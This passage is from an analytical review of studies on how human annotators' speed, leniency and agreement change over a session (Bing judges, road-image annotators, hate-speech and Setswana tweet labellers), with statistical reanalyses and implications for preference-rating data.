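Thomas and colleagues think the judges were getting tired. Checking a page for expertise, geographical fit and other qualities takes effort, and a tired judge may find it easier to assume the page is good enough. This would explain why judges got faster while their scores rose and became more alike.

Practice is the main alternative explanation for the speed-up. *Intelligent Topic Selection for Low-Cost Information Retrieval Evaluation* (2017) reports, using earlier data, that the median time per document was 15 seconds when assessors judged 8 documents on a topic and 9 seconds when they judged 128, and attributes the difference to familiarity with the topic. Bing's judges saw mixed queries, so they had less chance to build up this familiarity. People can also take time to get used to a scale. Crowdworkers in *Cheap IR Evaluation* (2020) were slow at first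 when they judged relevance on an unusual numerical scale, and sped up as they continued. But Bing's judges had used their five labels many times before, so practice could explain a new speed-up in each session only if its effect wore off between sessions.

Practice can raise scores too. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema argue that as rating gets easier, people mistake that ease for quality in the things they rate. In one experiment, described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make*, 168 students rated ten short stories in random order, one a day over two weeks. They tended to rate each story higher than the last and said that rating had become easier and more enjoyable, but they didn't think they had become more generous. Tiredness from a long session can't explain the rise, since the students read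 only one story a day, so leniency alone is poor evidence of fatigue.

The narrowing of the scores is harder to explain by practice. In *Modeling and Correcting Bias in Sequential Evaluation* (2022), 240 crowdworkers scored five items, with two workers for each possible order. Their scores spread out as they went on. They scored the weakest items lower when these came late and the best item slightly higher, presumably because they had learned what range to expect. The Bing judges' scores moved closer together, though over much longer sessions.

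The narrowing also doesn't look like a by-product of leniency. Suppose judges start by using all five labels equally often, so that two consecutive scores differ by 40 points on average. If enough labels then move up one step to raise the average score by 3.9 points, this difference shrinks by only about 0.3 points, whereas the estimate for Bing implies a fall of 4.8 points over 300 labels. Judges could produce the whole fall by repeating their previous label for 12% of pages. TREC assessors seem to have had a similar habit. In one collection, they called 42% of documents relevant when the previous one was relevant, compared with 20% overall. This may be because similar documents were next to each other, but Scholer and colleagues also found signs of the habit among the near-identical pairs, where the content can't explain a difference in labels.

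Thomas and colleagues point out that the interface could also contribute if the buttons for good scores are easier to click. But this would raise scores from the first page onwards. For scores to rise during the session, judges would have to rely on the easier buttons more and more, which is a form of reduced effort. Swapping the order of the buttons for some judges would test this.

Two other biases in the Bing data don't explain the rise either. Judges gave a page half a point more for each earlier page they had seen from the same website, so the fifth page scored about two points higher than the first. But this familiarity had almost no correlation with time in the session (r = 0.02). Judges also tended to repeat the first label of the session. Sessions that began with "perfect" had 47% more "perfect" labels later on, and those that began with "bad" had 9% more "bad" ones. Part of that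 pattern is probably due to lenient judges giving high labels throughout. The way the effect fades is better evidence that the first label influences later ones. The second label was more likely than the third to match the first, and the excess disappeared some time after the tenth, too early to explain scores that rise for hours.

The earlier research on boredom doesn't settle the matter. Thomas and colleagues cite two studies for the finding that boredom and fatigue increase, with mixed effects on quality: *Understanding Fatigue and its Impact in Crowdsourcing* (Zhang, Ding and Gu, 2018) and *Chain Reactions* (Cai, Iqbal and Teevan). *Chain Reactions* is a poor fit because its experiments didn't measure boredom or fatigue, although one of the ten people interviewed beforehand about how they write mentioned not wanting to get too tired. Crowdworkers did up to three short writing tasks in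 a row, such as fixing a repeated word or paraphrasing a sentence, and the median chain took 132 seconds. They finished the last task faster when the earlier ones were similar, and quality didn't change. If anything, this supports the explanation that people speed up through practice.

Reduced effort still seems the more likely explanation at Bing, because it accounts for the narrowing as well as the speed. The evidence doesn't show that tiredness caused the reduced effort, since boredom alone could produce the same pattern.

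### The session and the clock

Time of day affected scores more than an hour of work did. Average scores ranged from 3.79 points below the overall mean to 2.71 above it, depending on the judge's local time. A judge's scores would take six hours of work to drift by that full range. The day of the week mattered less, with averages from 1.02 points below the mean to 1.22 above. Its effect also varied by country. American judges gave higher scores at weekends, and Spanish judges gave very low scores on Mondays.

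Thomas and colleagues estimated these effects separately, so the figure of 1.09 points per hour isn't adjusted for the time of day. Judges give some of their lowest scores around 6 a.m. and some of their highest around 2 p.m., so the scores of someone who works from 6 to 2 would rise even if time spent working had no effect.

The researchers found that the session effect varied greatly with the hour of the day. It was 23 times higher at 8 a.m. and 5 p.m. and 15 times higher at 9 a.m. At night it reversed, from −16 times at 10 p.m. to −11 times at 4 a.m. The paper doesn't state which slope these multiples refer to. It can't be the average of 1.09, because 23 times that would be 25 points an hour. The signs still show that judges became more lenient the longer they worked during the day and stricter the longer they worked at night.

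The average slope therefore combines opposite trends, and it would be lower in a workforce with more night shifts. For a judge who works through the night, the four-point rise over 300 labels in the example would be a fall. The reversal is also hard to explain if judges become more generous because rating feels easier with practice, since that should happen at any hour. Reduced effort explains it more easily, because a judge who stops checking carefully could settle on a low label as well as a high one. Thomas and colleagues suggest a combination of fatigue and other daily patterns, and leave fuller modelling of the interactions to future work.

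### From scoring pages to choosing between answers

Bing's judges worked in conditions that favoured careful labelling. They read tens of pages of guidelines and examples, passed a qualifying test, and had their scores regularly compared with those of other judges and specialist auditors. They were paid by the hour, so they gained little by rushing. Thomas and colleagues expect larger effects among people with less training, weaker checks and more reason to work fast. That is plausible, but audits might also encourage some of the convergence, since an unsure judge who knows that scores will be compared has a reason to choose a common label.

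Growing leniency largely cancels out in preference ratings because it applies to both answers, but declining effort can still make the ratings worse. A rater who reads less of each long answer as the shift goes on may pick the worse one more often, or rely on a shortcut such as an answer's position on the screen.

Bing's judges showed a position bias when they compared two pages of search results side by side. Experienced judges made over 50,000 comparisons of about 5,000 pairs, with each page shown equally often on both sides. Being on the left increased a page's share of preferences by about 2%. The effect was much larger among 1,000 untrained judges, who compared a normal results page with an identical one on a bright green background that made the text hard to read. When the green page was on the left, 32% preferred it, compared with 21% when it was on the right.

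Thomas and colleagues didn't test whether this bias grew over a session. Showing each output equally often on each side would stop the bias from favouring either system, but raters who chose by position would still add noise to the labels.

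## Road-image annotators over a shift

In *Minority Reports*, Liao, Klugmann and colleagues (2025) fitted a curve to more than a million answers from professional annotators. Unlike the straight lines that the Bing researchers fitted to their judges' scores, a curve can show people warming up and then tiring. Liao and colleagues wanted to save money by predicting which answers the majority would outvote, so that a platform needn't pay for them.

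The annotators looked at crops, small sections of images from car-mounted cameras in European traffic. The crops came from two public collections. Developers of self-driving cars need such images to train software that detects pedestrians and cyclists. The annotators answered "yes", "no" or "can't solve" to questions such as whether the object was a human being, on a bicycle, or a reflection in a window. They chose their own hours and took tasks from a queue.

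| | EuroCity Persons | Zenseact Open Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 18–23 January 2023 | 16–17 July 2024 |
| Annotators | 94 | 18 |
| Answers analysed | 1,035,491 | 175,962 |
| Questions per crop | 6 | 1 |
| Average time per answer | 0.9 seconds | 1.1 seconds |
| "Can't solve" answers | 1.3% | 4.6% |
| Minority reports | 4.2% | 5.2% |

A minority report is an answer that contradicts the majority vote on that question, or any "can't solve".

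### The model and its curve

Liao and colleagues used a logistic regression, which predicts the odds of an event. A 5% chance of a minority report means odds of 5 to 95, or 0.053. With p for the chance that annotator j gives a minority report on crop i, the model is

log(p / (1 − p)) = u_i + v_j + β₁t + β₂t² + controls

where u_i is higher for ambiguous crops and v_j is higher for annotators who often disagree with the others. The controls are the question and the day. The time t is the number of hours the annotator has been working continuously, and it restarts from zero after any task that takes more than ten minutes.

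The squared term allows the curve to bend. Because the terms add up on a logarithmic scale, each one multiplies the odds. In the EuroCity data, the full model's multipliers (called odds ratios) are 0.542 for time and 1.212 for time squared, so after t hours the odds are

0.542^t × 1.212^(t²)

times what they were at the start. The first factor dominates early and the second takes over later. The odds are lowest after about 1.6 hours, and return to their starting level after twice that time.

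| Hours of continuous work | Odds relative to the start | Chance of a minority report, if 5% at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5% |
| 0.7 | 0.72 | 3.7% |
| 1.6 | 0.61 | 3.1% |
| 3.2 | 1.0 | 5% |
| 4 | 1.9 | 9% |

Read literally, the curve shows a long warm-up followed by exhaustion. The two halves don't have equally good support.

### How much data lies behind the rise

Few annotators can have spent much time on the rising part of the curve. At 0.9 seconds each, a million answers take about 259 hours. Liao and colleagues dropped six people who had done fewer than 100 tasks, so the others averaged about 2.9 hours each over the six days. The 373 sessions after the first 36 hours of the study had a median length of 41 minutes, so at least half of them ended while the fitted odds were still falling. The appendix gives the number of annotators who passed 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 tasks, but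 not the number who worked three or four hours without a break.

A quadratic curve has to turn somewhere, even if the data do not. In *Bending Over Backwards*, Simonsohn (2025) reanalysed a survey in which employees' creativity seemed to rise with their use of AI and then fall. About 38% of the employees were at the low end of the scale and less than 10% at the high end. The curve fell at the high end only because it was fitted to a steep rise at the low end, and the fall disappeared when Simonsohn removed the employees with the lowest AI use. Something similar could have happened with the road images, with the curve inverted. If annotators improved quickly in the first half-hour and then stayed level, a quadratic fitted mostly to short sessions could still curve upwards after two hours.

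A significant squared term doesn't rule out a curve that flattens without turning. Simonsohn (2017) showed in the post *Two-lines* that under realistic conditions the usual test can wrongly find a U-shape every time, even when the true relationship is logarithmic and never turns. Learning curves often flatten this way. Simonsohn proposes fitting one line to the low values and another to the high values, and accepting a U-shape only if the two slopes have opposite signs and are both significant. Liao and colleagues don't report such a test. They do show that minority reports followed a U-shape over the hours of some days, but they averaged by time of day, which mixes people who had just started with people who had been working for a while.

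The early improvement is supported by more data. It is also consistent with an image-labelling experiment. *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators* (2023) reports that accuracy tended to rise, and time per image to fall, as people labelled more images. But the model for the road images has no term for tenure. If annotators learned the task once, during their first session, some of that learning would appear in the model's estimates as a warm-up that happens in every session.

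### What counts as a break, and who works longest

Liao and colleagues repeated the analysis with breaks of different lengths, using a simpler model without worker or crop effects. They call the result robust because both time terms stayed significant and the curve kept its U-shape. Its size changed enormously, as the odds ratios in the appendix imply:

| Shortest break that ends a session | Odds are lowest after | Odds at that point | Odds after 4 hours |
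|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 1.1 hours | 0.70 | 8.3 |
| 10 minutes | 1.3 hours | 0.55 | 7.6 |
| 30 minutes | 1.6 hours | 0.83 | 1.2 |
| 60 minutes | 2.3 hours | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With a one-hour limit on breaks within a session, which the Bing researchers used, the curve is nearly flat for the first four hours. One explanation is that short breaks restore people's attention, but a long limit counts someone who has just had a half-hour lunch as still tiring. Another is that a long limit joins short sessions together, which puts more answers into the later hours, where the curve would otherwise depend on a few unusual stretches of work. We can't tell which explanation is right without the number of answers at each hour.

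The other large change comes from controlling for differences between workers and between crops. With the ten-minute limit, the odds after four hours are 7.6 times the starting level in the simple model. They fall to 2.8 times with a separate baseline for each worker, and to 1.9 times with one for each crop as well. Most of the apparent fatigue therefore came from differences between workers and between crops. Annotators who disagreed more at any hour seem to have worked the longest stretches, and they may have got harder crops later on. The platform requested between five and twelve answers per question, depending on how ambiguous it seemed, so difficult questions kept returning to the queue.

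Even the full model assumes that everyone follows the same curve, so a few people with long sessions could determine the shape of its later part. The model also treats answers as independent after adjusting for the worker and the crop, although the researchers' checks point to some correlation between a person's successive answers. Ignoring that correlation in a million answers from 88 people makes significance tests look more decisive than they are.

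### The second dataset

In their conclusion, Liao and colleagues list "within-shift fatigue" among the predictors of minority reports in their re-annotated datasets. The Zenseact data don't support this. In the simplest model, the odds ratios for both time terms are above 1 (1.023 and 1.103), so disagreement rises from the start, with no warm-up. Once the model includes a baseline for each worker, neither term is significant. In the full model, the ratios are 0.981 and 1.011, which imply that the odds of disagreement dip by less than 1% and are only 10% above their starting level after four hours.

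The smaller sample doesn't explain the difference. The 95% confidence interval for the squared term runs from about 0.97 to 1.06, below the 1.212 in the EuroCity data. The interval is probably too narrow because it has the same problem as the EuroCity significance tests, but the gap is very wide.

In the Zenseact model, the odds of a "can't solve" answer after four hours were about 5.3 times the starting level, but only 1.1 times once the model included a separate baseline for each annotator. Because there were only 18 annotators, one or two who worked long hours and often answered "can't solve" could have produced nearly all of the apparent fatigue.

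The second dataset is a poor test of whether people make more mistakes, though, because most of its minority reports were "can't solve" answers. "Can't solve" made up 4.6% of all answers, and minority reports 5.2%. Since every "can't solve" counts as a minority report, only about 0.6% of answers were a "yes" or "no" that went against the majority. In the EuroCity data, "can't solve" accounted for roughly three in ten minority reports, so that curve mostly shows people contradicting the majority rather than declining to answer.

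### Time compared with people and pictures

In the EuroCity data, how long an annotator had been working did little to predict a minority report. Liao and colleagues measured fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a model that gives every answer the same risk and approaches 1 as the predictions become perfect. It can be used to compare models of the same data, but it isn't a share of variance.

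| Model | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Question and day only | 0.091 |
| With time | 0.097 |
| With time and worker effects | 0.167 |
| With time and crop effects | 0.153 |
| With all three | 0.220 |

Worker effects improved the fit about eleven times as much as time did. The researchers also measured the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen minority report than to a randomly chosen majority answer. Time raised this probability by 0.009, worker effects by a further 0.072 and crop effects by 0.138. The crop figure is overstated because the researchers tested the models on the same data they had fitted them to, and each crop had only about 32 answers. The worker effects are more reliable because there were nearly 12,000 answers per person.

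These measures depend on how many answers come from each part of the curve. If hardly anyone works past four hours, time could matter a lot after that point and still explain little. Odds ratios avoid this problem. The full model predicts that annotators improve over the first 41 minutes, but that after four hours their odds of a minority report are about three times as high as at the best point. An annotator one standard deviation more prone to minority reports than average has 3.3 times the average odds. Even if the late rise is real, four hours of work does about as much harm as replacing an average annotator with a fairly weak one. The question matters more than either, since asking whether the object is on a bicycle, rather than whether it is a reflection, multiplies the odds by 16.

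A platform with sessions like these would gain more from finding its weaker annotators and ambiguous images than from shortening shifts. Liao and colleagues' method for skipping unnecessary answers left out time worked, because skipping tasks would change how long people had been working. In a simulation on the EuroCity data, the method removed 35% of the answers while preserving more than 99.9% of the majority votes.

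*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) studied 22 airport security screeners who inspected X-ray images of cabin bags for up to an hour, instead of the 20 minutes that European rules allow. The system inserted pictures of fictional threats into some images, so these had known answers, like gold items. The share of threats that screeners caught stayed stable over the hour at low and average workloads, and fell only when bags came quickly. Differences between screeners accounted for 9.9% of the variation in detection, compared with 1.8% for time, workload, date and time of day together. The screeners could stop when they felt tired, and sessions averaged 35 minutes, so this study too provides little evidence about long shifts.

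### Disagreement as a stand-in for error

A minority answer isn't necessarily a mistake, and Liao and colleagues acknowledge that apparently wrong answers can contain useful information. "Can't solve" is the clearest example. *No Need to Sacrifice Data Quality for Quantity* (Klugmann, Mahmood and colleagues, 2024), by some of the same researchers, treats it as strong evidence that an image is ambiguous. On the paper's ambiguity scale from 0 to 1, a yes/no question scores 0 if all annotators give the same answer, and 0.6 if a fifth say "can't solve" and the rest agree. The researchers asked 20 online gamers about each of 32,711 image crops from the EuroCity collection, and "can't solve" was the most common answer for 2,773 of the crops. An annotator who gives that answer about a blurred shape may be the most careful person in the group, but the fatigue model counts it against them.

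The warm-up could even come from annotators taking less care. About 80% of the EuroCity answers were "no", since few objects on a street are posters, mannequins or reflections. An annotator who gets into the habit of clicking "no" will agree with the majority more often on these questions and stop answering "can't solve". Minority reports could then fall while the annotator misses more of the rare objects. Similarly, as the session went on, the airport screeners decided faster and sent fewer bags for a manual search, and when bags came quickly they also missed more threats. Separate curves for missed "yes" answers, false "yes" answers and "can't solve" would help distinguish practice from habit.

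### Seconds per answer and minutes per comparison

The turning point in the road-image curve shouldn't be used to set the length of a preference-rating shift. Time and number of answers rise almost together in that data, so it isn't clear from the curve which one affects quality. In 1.6 hours, an annotator who takes 0.9 seconds per answer gives about 6,400 answers, while a preference rater who spends three minutes on each pair of long chatbot replies makes 32 comparisons. If improvement depends on the number of answers, the rater could still be improving at the end of the day. But if fatigue depends on hours worked, the rater might tire on the same schedule as the annotator, or sooner because reading takes more effort.

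The need for a separate baseline for each worker carries over better to preference rating. The raters who work the longest shifts may have unusual tastes, and without these baselines their disagreement with colleagues would look like fatigue.

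## Hate-speech labels across a batch of fifty tweets

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) reanalysed tweet labels that Kern and colleagues had collected, looking for changes within 50 items. They found that annotators called later tweets hateful or offensive less often than earlier ones. The task was much shorter than that of the road-image annotators, who gave thousands of answers in a shift.

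The 3,000 tweets were randomly divided into 60 batches of 50. The annotators were 908 Americans from Prolific, an online platform for paid research participants, and each labelled one batch in one of five screen designs. Three people labelled each batch in each design, for a total of 15 per batch and 44,550 annotations. Beck and colleagues fitted a straight line to the chance of each label, "hateful" or "offensive", at positions 1 to 50. The chance fell by 0.057 percentage points per tweet for "hateful" and 0.090 for "offensive", or about 2.8 and 4.5 points between the first tweet and the last. Over the whole batch, annotators applied an average of 0.7 fewer "hateful" labels and 1.1 fewer "offensive" labels than if the starting rates had held.

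| Design | Hate speech: share of labels | Change, first to last tweet | Offensive: share of labels | Change, first to last tweet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: both labels on one screen | 26.8% | −1.9 | 51.6% | −5.9* |
| B: hate speech, then offensive, for each tweet | 29.6% | −1.5 | 58.8% | −5.3* |
| C: offensive, then hate speech, for each tweet | 28.2% | −3.4* | 58.5% | −6.8* |
| D: hate speech for all 50, then offensive for all 50 | 33.5% | −1.5 | 54.4% | −0.8 |
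| E: offensive for all 50, then hate speech for all 50 | 31.8% | −5.8* | 59.0% | −3.2 |

The changes are in percentage points, and an asterisk marks the five slopes that the paper reports as significant.

The slopes show that people became more or less ready to apply a label as they worked, but the quality of their labels didn't necessarily decline. An annotator who flags 31 tweets in 100 at the start and 28 in 100 at the end may have begun to overlook three hateful tweets, or may have stopped flagging three that were merely rude. Without gold answers, we can't tell which happened, and Beck and colleagues don't report whether the 15 annotators agreed less on later tweets.

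### The same order for all 15 annotators

The order within each batch was random, but everyone who labelled the batch saw the same order, so each position contains only 60 different tweets. If the 60 in first place happened to be nastier than the 60 in last place, the share of positive labels would fall even if the annotators' behaviour stayed the same. Beck and colleagues acknowledge the fixed order as a limitation and say that a failure of the randomisation might explain the slopes. Even successful randomisation would leave chance differences between positions, which the reported standard errors don't account for.

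For n independent yes/no labels spread evenly over the 50 positions, the standard error of the slope is

SE = √(p(1 − p)) / (s√n)

where p is the share of positive labels and s is 14.43, the standard deviation of the numbers 1 to 50. With p = 0.30 and n = 44,550, this gives 0.00015, the figure in the paper for hate speech. The average share of 56.5% for offensive language gives 0.00016, which also matches. The published test thus treats 15 labels of one tweet as if they came from 15 different tweets.

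The following correction is not in the paper. Assume that the share of annotators who would call a tweet hateful varies between tweets with a standard deviation of 0.3. The evidence then consists of 3,000 tweet averages. Each has a variance of 0.09 from differences between tweets, plus (0.21 − 0.09)/15 = 0.008 from disagreement among annotators, for a standard deviation of about 0.313. So

SE = 0.313 / (14.43 × √3000) ≈ 0.0004

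The hate-speech slope is now only 1.4 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.15), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 6.6 points over the batch to a rise of 1.0. The evidence for the offensive-language slope is stronger, at 2.2 standard errors from zero (p ≈ 0.025).

A spread of 0.3 is realistic. Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, had seven language models label the same 3,000 tweets, and their estimates imply a spread between tweets of 0.35 for hate speech and 0.31 for offensive language. People may differ from models, but the human labels point to similar values. Kern and colleagues found that the majority labels from different designs had an average chance-corrected agreement of 0.53 for hate speech and 0.69 for offensive language. If the tweets' rates follow a beta distribution, a common assumption for shares, those figures imply spreads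 of a little under 0.3 and about 0.37. With the larger spread, the offensive-language slope is 1.9 standard errors from zero, so the drop in offensive-language labels is borderline. The drop in hate-speech labels could easily be chance.

Beck and colleagues also controlled for the annotator, the batch and the design, one at a time, and the slopes barely changed. None of these controls removes differences between tweets in the same batch. Controlling for the tweet would, but it would also remove the effect of position, because each tweet appeared in only one position.

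Five of the ten results are significant, and with a spread of 0.3, four of those five would still pass a corrected test, all except hate speech in design C. But they are less reassuring than they seem, because every design used the same tweets in the same order. If the nastiest tweets came early in the batch, the trend would be downward in all five designs.

Crowdsourcing tasks often show every annotator the items in the same order. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, showed that adding annotators doesn't remove the bias this creates. In their machine translation data, individual workers scored a sentence 0.18 standard deviations higher after a good translation than after a bad one. The gap was still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged, because all 15 had seen the same sentence beforehand. They recommend giving each annotator a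 separate random order. Beck and colleagues also recommend random ordering, but their tweets were already in random order.

No later work seems to have corrected the slopes. Beck's 2025 doctoral dissertation, *Improving Annotation Quality*, includes the paper, repeats the result and describes it as small. Reiter and colleagues reanalysed the human labels by screen design, not by position. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why annotators disagree about offensive language, cites the finding but doesn't account for order in its own analysis. The tweet data are public and include each tweet's position, so a corrected test would be easy to run.

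### Fatigue, contrast, desensitisation or saved effort

In the same data, the fixed tweet order can't distort a comparison between designs D and E, because both used the same 50 tweets in the same order. Annotators were randomly assigned to a design. They judged offensive language in their first pass through the tweets in design E and in their second pass in design D. The share of "offensive" labels was 59.0% in the first pass and 54.4% in the second. For hate speech, it was 33.5% in the first pass and 31.8% in the second.

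In designs B and C, where the two questions alternated, the share of tweets labeled offensive was almost the same whichever question came first, so answering the hate-speech question first doesn't by itself explain the drop for offensive language. The drop may instead come from having already made 50 decisions. Kern and colleagues suggest that fatigue in the second pass is one reason models scored worse when tested on design D's offensive-language labels. However, annotators in the second pass were also seeing every tweet again, and an insult may seem milder the second time. With only about 180 annotators per design, differences between the groups could also account for some of the gap.

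Beck and colleagues also favour fatigue or boredom, mainly because the pattern of slopes across designs doesn't fit the other explanations they considered, but the evidence is thin. If tiredness built up with each click, the slopes should be steeper in designs B and C, where people went through 100 screens, than in design A, where they went through 50. For offensive language, the three slopes are nearly the same. Beck and colleagues infer that the number of tweets matters more than the number of screens, but a chance pattern in the shared order would also produce similar slopes.

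Contrast with earlier tweets might also explain the trend. In an earlier experiment that Beck describes, annotators rated a tweet as less hateful when it followed a more hateful one. But when tweets appear in random order, the preceding tweet is on average about equally hateful at every position after the first, so contrast between neighbours distorts individual labels without creating a trend. Contrast would create a trend only if annotators remembered the worst tweets so far and raised their threshold for calling a tweet hateful. Hate-speech labels should then drop quickly over the first few tweets and level off, but a straight-line fit can't distinguish that pattern from a steady decline.

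Desensitisation, in which people react less strongly to abuse after reading a lot of it, can't be the only reason ratings fall, because they also fall when nothing is offensive. Berenbon, McHugh and Anyidoho (2024), in *Bias in job analysis survey ratings attributed to order effects*, found that respondents to a long survey about the tasks in a job rated later tasks lower on qualities such as importance, even though the blocks were in random order. Ratings don't always fall, either. Bing's judges became more lenient over a session, and when the two people who labelled phrases as "annoying" for Zamaraeva and colleagues were shown hidden repeats, they changed five to "annoying" and four away from it.

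The last possibility is that annotators avoid positive answers to save effort. Kern and colleagues note that survey respondents sometimes give false answers to make a survey shorter. Here, a "yes" about a tweet doesn't seem to have led to further questions, so avoiding it would have saved little work. The exception is design A, where marking a tweet as both hateful and offensive took two ticks and "neither" took one, but the slopes there were no steeper than in designs B and C. Answering "no" may still have saved mental effort, since a "yes" requires finding something wrong with the tweet, while "no" can be the default when nothing stands out.

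### Signs of learning in the same number of items

*How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* starts from the opposite claim, that crowdworkers' labels become more reliable towards the end of a session. In support, it cites one study on training crowdworkers, another on limiting the time they have to judge search results, and *How do annotators label short texts?* (Rabiger, Spiliopoulou and Saygın, 2018), whose data it reuses.

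In that experiment, 44 computer science students in Germany and Turkey labelled tweets about the first debate between Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump. They decided whether each tweet was relevant, whether it was factual and, if not, whether it was positive or negative. The tweet-difficulty study measured reliability indirectly. The researchers trained a simple program on a few of a student's labels, tested how well it predicted the rest, and took better predictions as a sign of more reliable labels.

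Programs trained on easy tweets beat those trained on difficult ones in 13 of 54 comparisons for the students' first 25 tweets and 36 of 54 for the next 25. The researchers suggest that early labels may be so noisy that they hide the effect of difficulty. This is indirect evidence that the students learned as they labeled. The comparisons reuse the same students and tweets with different settings, so they provide much less evidence than 54 independent tests would. Labels can also be predictable without being good, for example when a bored student calls every tweet factual.

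The translation ratings provide better evidence. Workers scored 100 translations in a row on a 100-point scale, and each score was biased towards the one before it. Mathur and colleagues found that, among reliable workers, a previous score 10 points higher raised the next by 0.44 points in the first third of the batch, 0.32 in the second and 0.15 in the last. They think workers were getting used to the task and the scale. Workers who failed the quality checks showed no such improvement. The study does not test whether scores drifted overall, because it compared each score with the average from workers who saw the translations in the same order, and that average would include any shared drift.

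Both tweet studies cover the first 50 items, so we can't reconcile their findings by saying that people learn in short sessions and tire in long ones. But hate-speech labels can become rarer and more consistent at the same time. Annotators may start with a vague idea of hate speech, flag doubtful tweets to be safe, and then settle on a stricter standard. In that case, most of the decline in hate-speech labels should come in the first 10 or 20 tweets, and annotators should agree more on a tweet when they see it late in the batch than when they see it early. If annotators are getting tired, the decline should continue to the end of the batch and agreement should drop. Testing this requires new labels from annotators who each see the tweets in a different order.

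A stricter standard would mostly cancel out when a preference rater compares two answers, as leniency does, but it would matter if the rater also had to flag harmful answers. The fixed order is a bigger concern for preference data. If several raters get the same comparisons in the same order, combining their votes doesn't remove the influence of the preceding pair. Mathur and colleagues expected little harm to overall rankings of translation systems, which average over many sentences, but warned against training automatic metrics on single-sentence scores. Reward models, which learn to predict raters' choices and help train language models, also learn from individual comparisons.

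## Agreement across seven batches of Setswana tweets

In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three undergraduates who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of South Africa and Botswana, from mid-March to late May. The students were native speakers and were paid by the hour. They marked each tweet as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. They practised on 65 tweets in two rounds, discussing their disagreements in between, and then labelled seven batches of 500. The software recorded the time of every label.

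### An "excellent" average

Agreement, measured by free-marginal kappa, fell by about a third between the first batch and the last. The right-hand column below is derived from kappa with five possible labels and does not appear in the paper.

| | Kappa | Pairs of labels that differ |
|---|---|---|
| Batch 1 | 0.92 | 6% |
| Batch 4 | 0.82 | 14% |
| Batch 5 | 0.64 | 29% |
| Batch 7 | 0.60 | 32% |
| All tweets | 0.76 | 19% |

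More than half of the fall came between batches 4 and 5. By a rough calculation, that drop is seven times its standard error, so it isn't chance.

The overall kappa of 0.76 counts as "excellent" under a common convention that sets the threshold at 0.75, but strong agreement in the early batches hides weak agreement in the later ones. Batches 5 to 7 contain 42% of the tweets, and each scored below 0.65.

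Most similar datasets report only overall agreement. *AfriSenti* (2023), a collection of tweets in 14 African languages, reports one kappa per language, between 0.40 and 0.75 for all except Afaan Oromo, which scored lower. Overall agreement on the Setswana tweets is higher than all of these figures, but agreement in the last three batches is not. Agreement could have declined similarly in any of the AfriSenti languages, and a single kappa would not show it.

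### Speed, length and language

The students' median time between one label and the next dropped from about 20 seconds in the practice round to under 9 seconds by batch 6. The largest speed-up came between batches 1 and 2, when agreement was stable, and speed had levelled off before agreement dropped sharply in batch 5. As with the Visual Genome verifiers, working faster didn't necessarily make the work worse.

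Abdulmumin and colleagues also found that the students spent about as long on tweets they disagreed on as on those they agreed on. This is weaker evidence because two effects could cancel out. Annotators take longer on hard tweets and disagree about them more, but they also disagree more when they rush.

Agreement varied little with the length or language of the tweets. Kappa was 0.77 for the shortest tweets and 0.73 for the longest. It was 0.757 both for tweets that a language-identification program classed as Setswana and for those where it ranked another language first, usually the closely related Northern Sotho.

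These tests don't rule out harder tweets in the later batches. About 70% of the disagreements were between "negative" and "neutral", which the researchers attribute to indirect and ironic political commentary, and even a short tweet in plain Setswana can be ironic. If later batches contained more of this commentary, agreement would have fallen even if the students hadn't changed. The researchers expect much higher agreement on the same tweets under better scheduling, but nobody has relabelled them.

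One passage of the paper says that confusion between negative and neutral intensified, but another says it was stable while confusion spread across all labels. The kappas imply that only about 500 of the 2,080 or so disagreements arose before batch 4. Since 1,448 disagreements were between negative and neutral, more than 900 of these must have come from the last four batches. The confusion therefore did grow, possibly because the students became careless, the tweets got harder, or the students' ideas of what counts as negative diverged.

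### Longer runs of the same label

Runs of identical labels grew from an average length of about 1.4–1.5 in the practice round to 1.7–1.9 in batches 6 and 7. The trend was clear for students B and C and weaker for A. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret the longer runs as a sign of "autopilot", or labelling without much thought.

However, runs also get longer when one label becomes more common. If three labels with shares p₁, p₂ and p₃ come in random order, the average run is

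1 / (1 − p₁² − p₂² − p₃²)

The paper doesn't make this comparison, but its final counts allow it. With 520 positive, 1,445 negative and 1,489 neutral tweets, the formula gives an average run of 1.62 for a fully attentive annotator. Runs in the practice round were slightly shorter, averaging 1.45, but with only about 45 runs per student, the difference could easily be chance.

A modest change in the mix of labels would produce the later average run lengths. If a student labels 57% of a batch neutral, 33% negative and 10% positive, random order gives an average run of 1.8 identical labels. With 62% neutral and 28% negative, the average is 1.9. The researchers also counted runs of five or more identical labels, which they call a conservative indicator of inattention. But random order produces about eight such runs in 500 tweets with the final label shares, and about 14 if 57% are neutral.

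Even attentive annotators' answers depend on the ones they gave before. In one task that Mathur and colleagues analysed, crowdworkers judged which of two events happened first. Among workers who were at least 60% accurate, the odds of giving an answer were about 43% lower if they had just given the same one. This may be the gambler's fallacy, in which people expect answers to alternate. The habit shortens runs of identical answers, so if it faded with practice, runs would get longer while the labels improved.

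A better test would shuffle each student's labels within each batch and compare the runs of identical labels before and after shuffling. Even if the real runs were longer, repeating labels without reading would probably explain less than half of the decline in agreement. If B and C each did this on 15% of tweets, their average run would lengthen from 1.6 to 1.9 tweets. With A labelling as before, kappa would fall from 0.92 to about 0.79, but it actually fell to 0.60.

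### Three labels within a minute

The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three students labelled a tweet.

| Time between first and last label | Tweets | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1 minute | 901 | 0.98 |
| 1–60 minutes | 120 | 0.80 |
| 1 hour to 1 day | 386 | 0.80 |
| Over 1 day | 2,148 | 0.65 |

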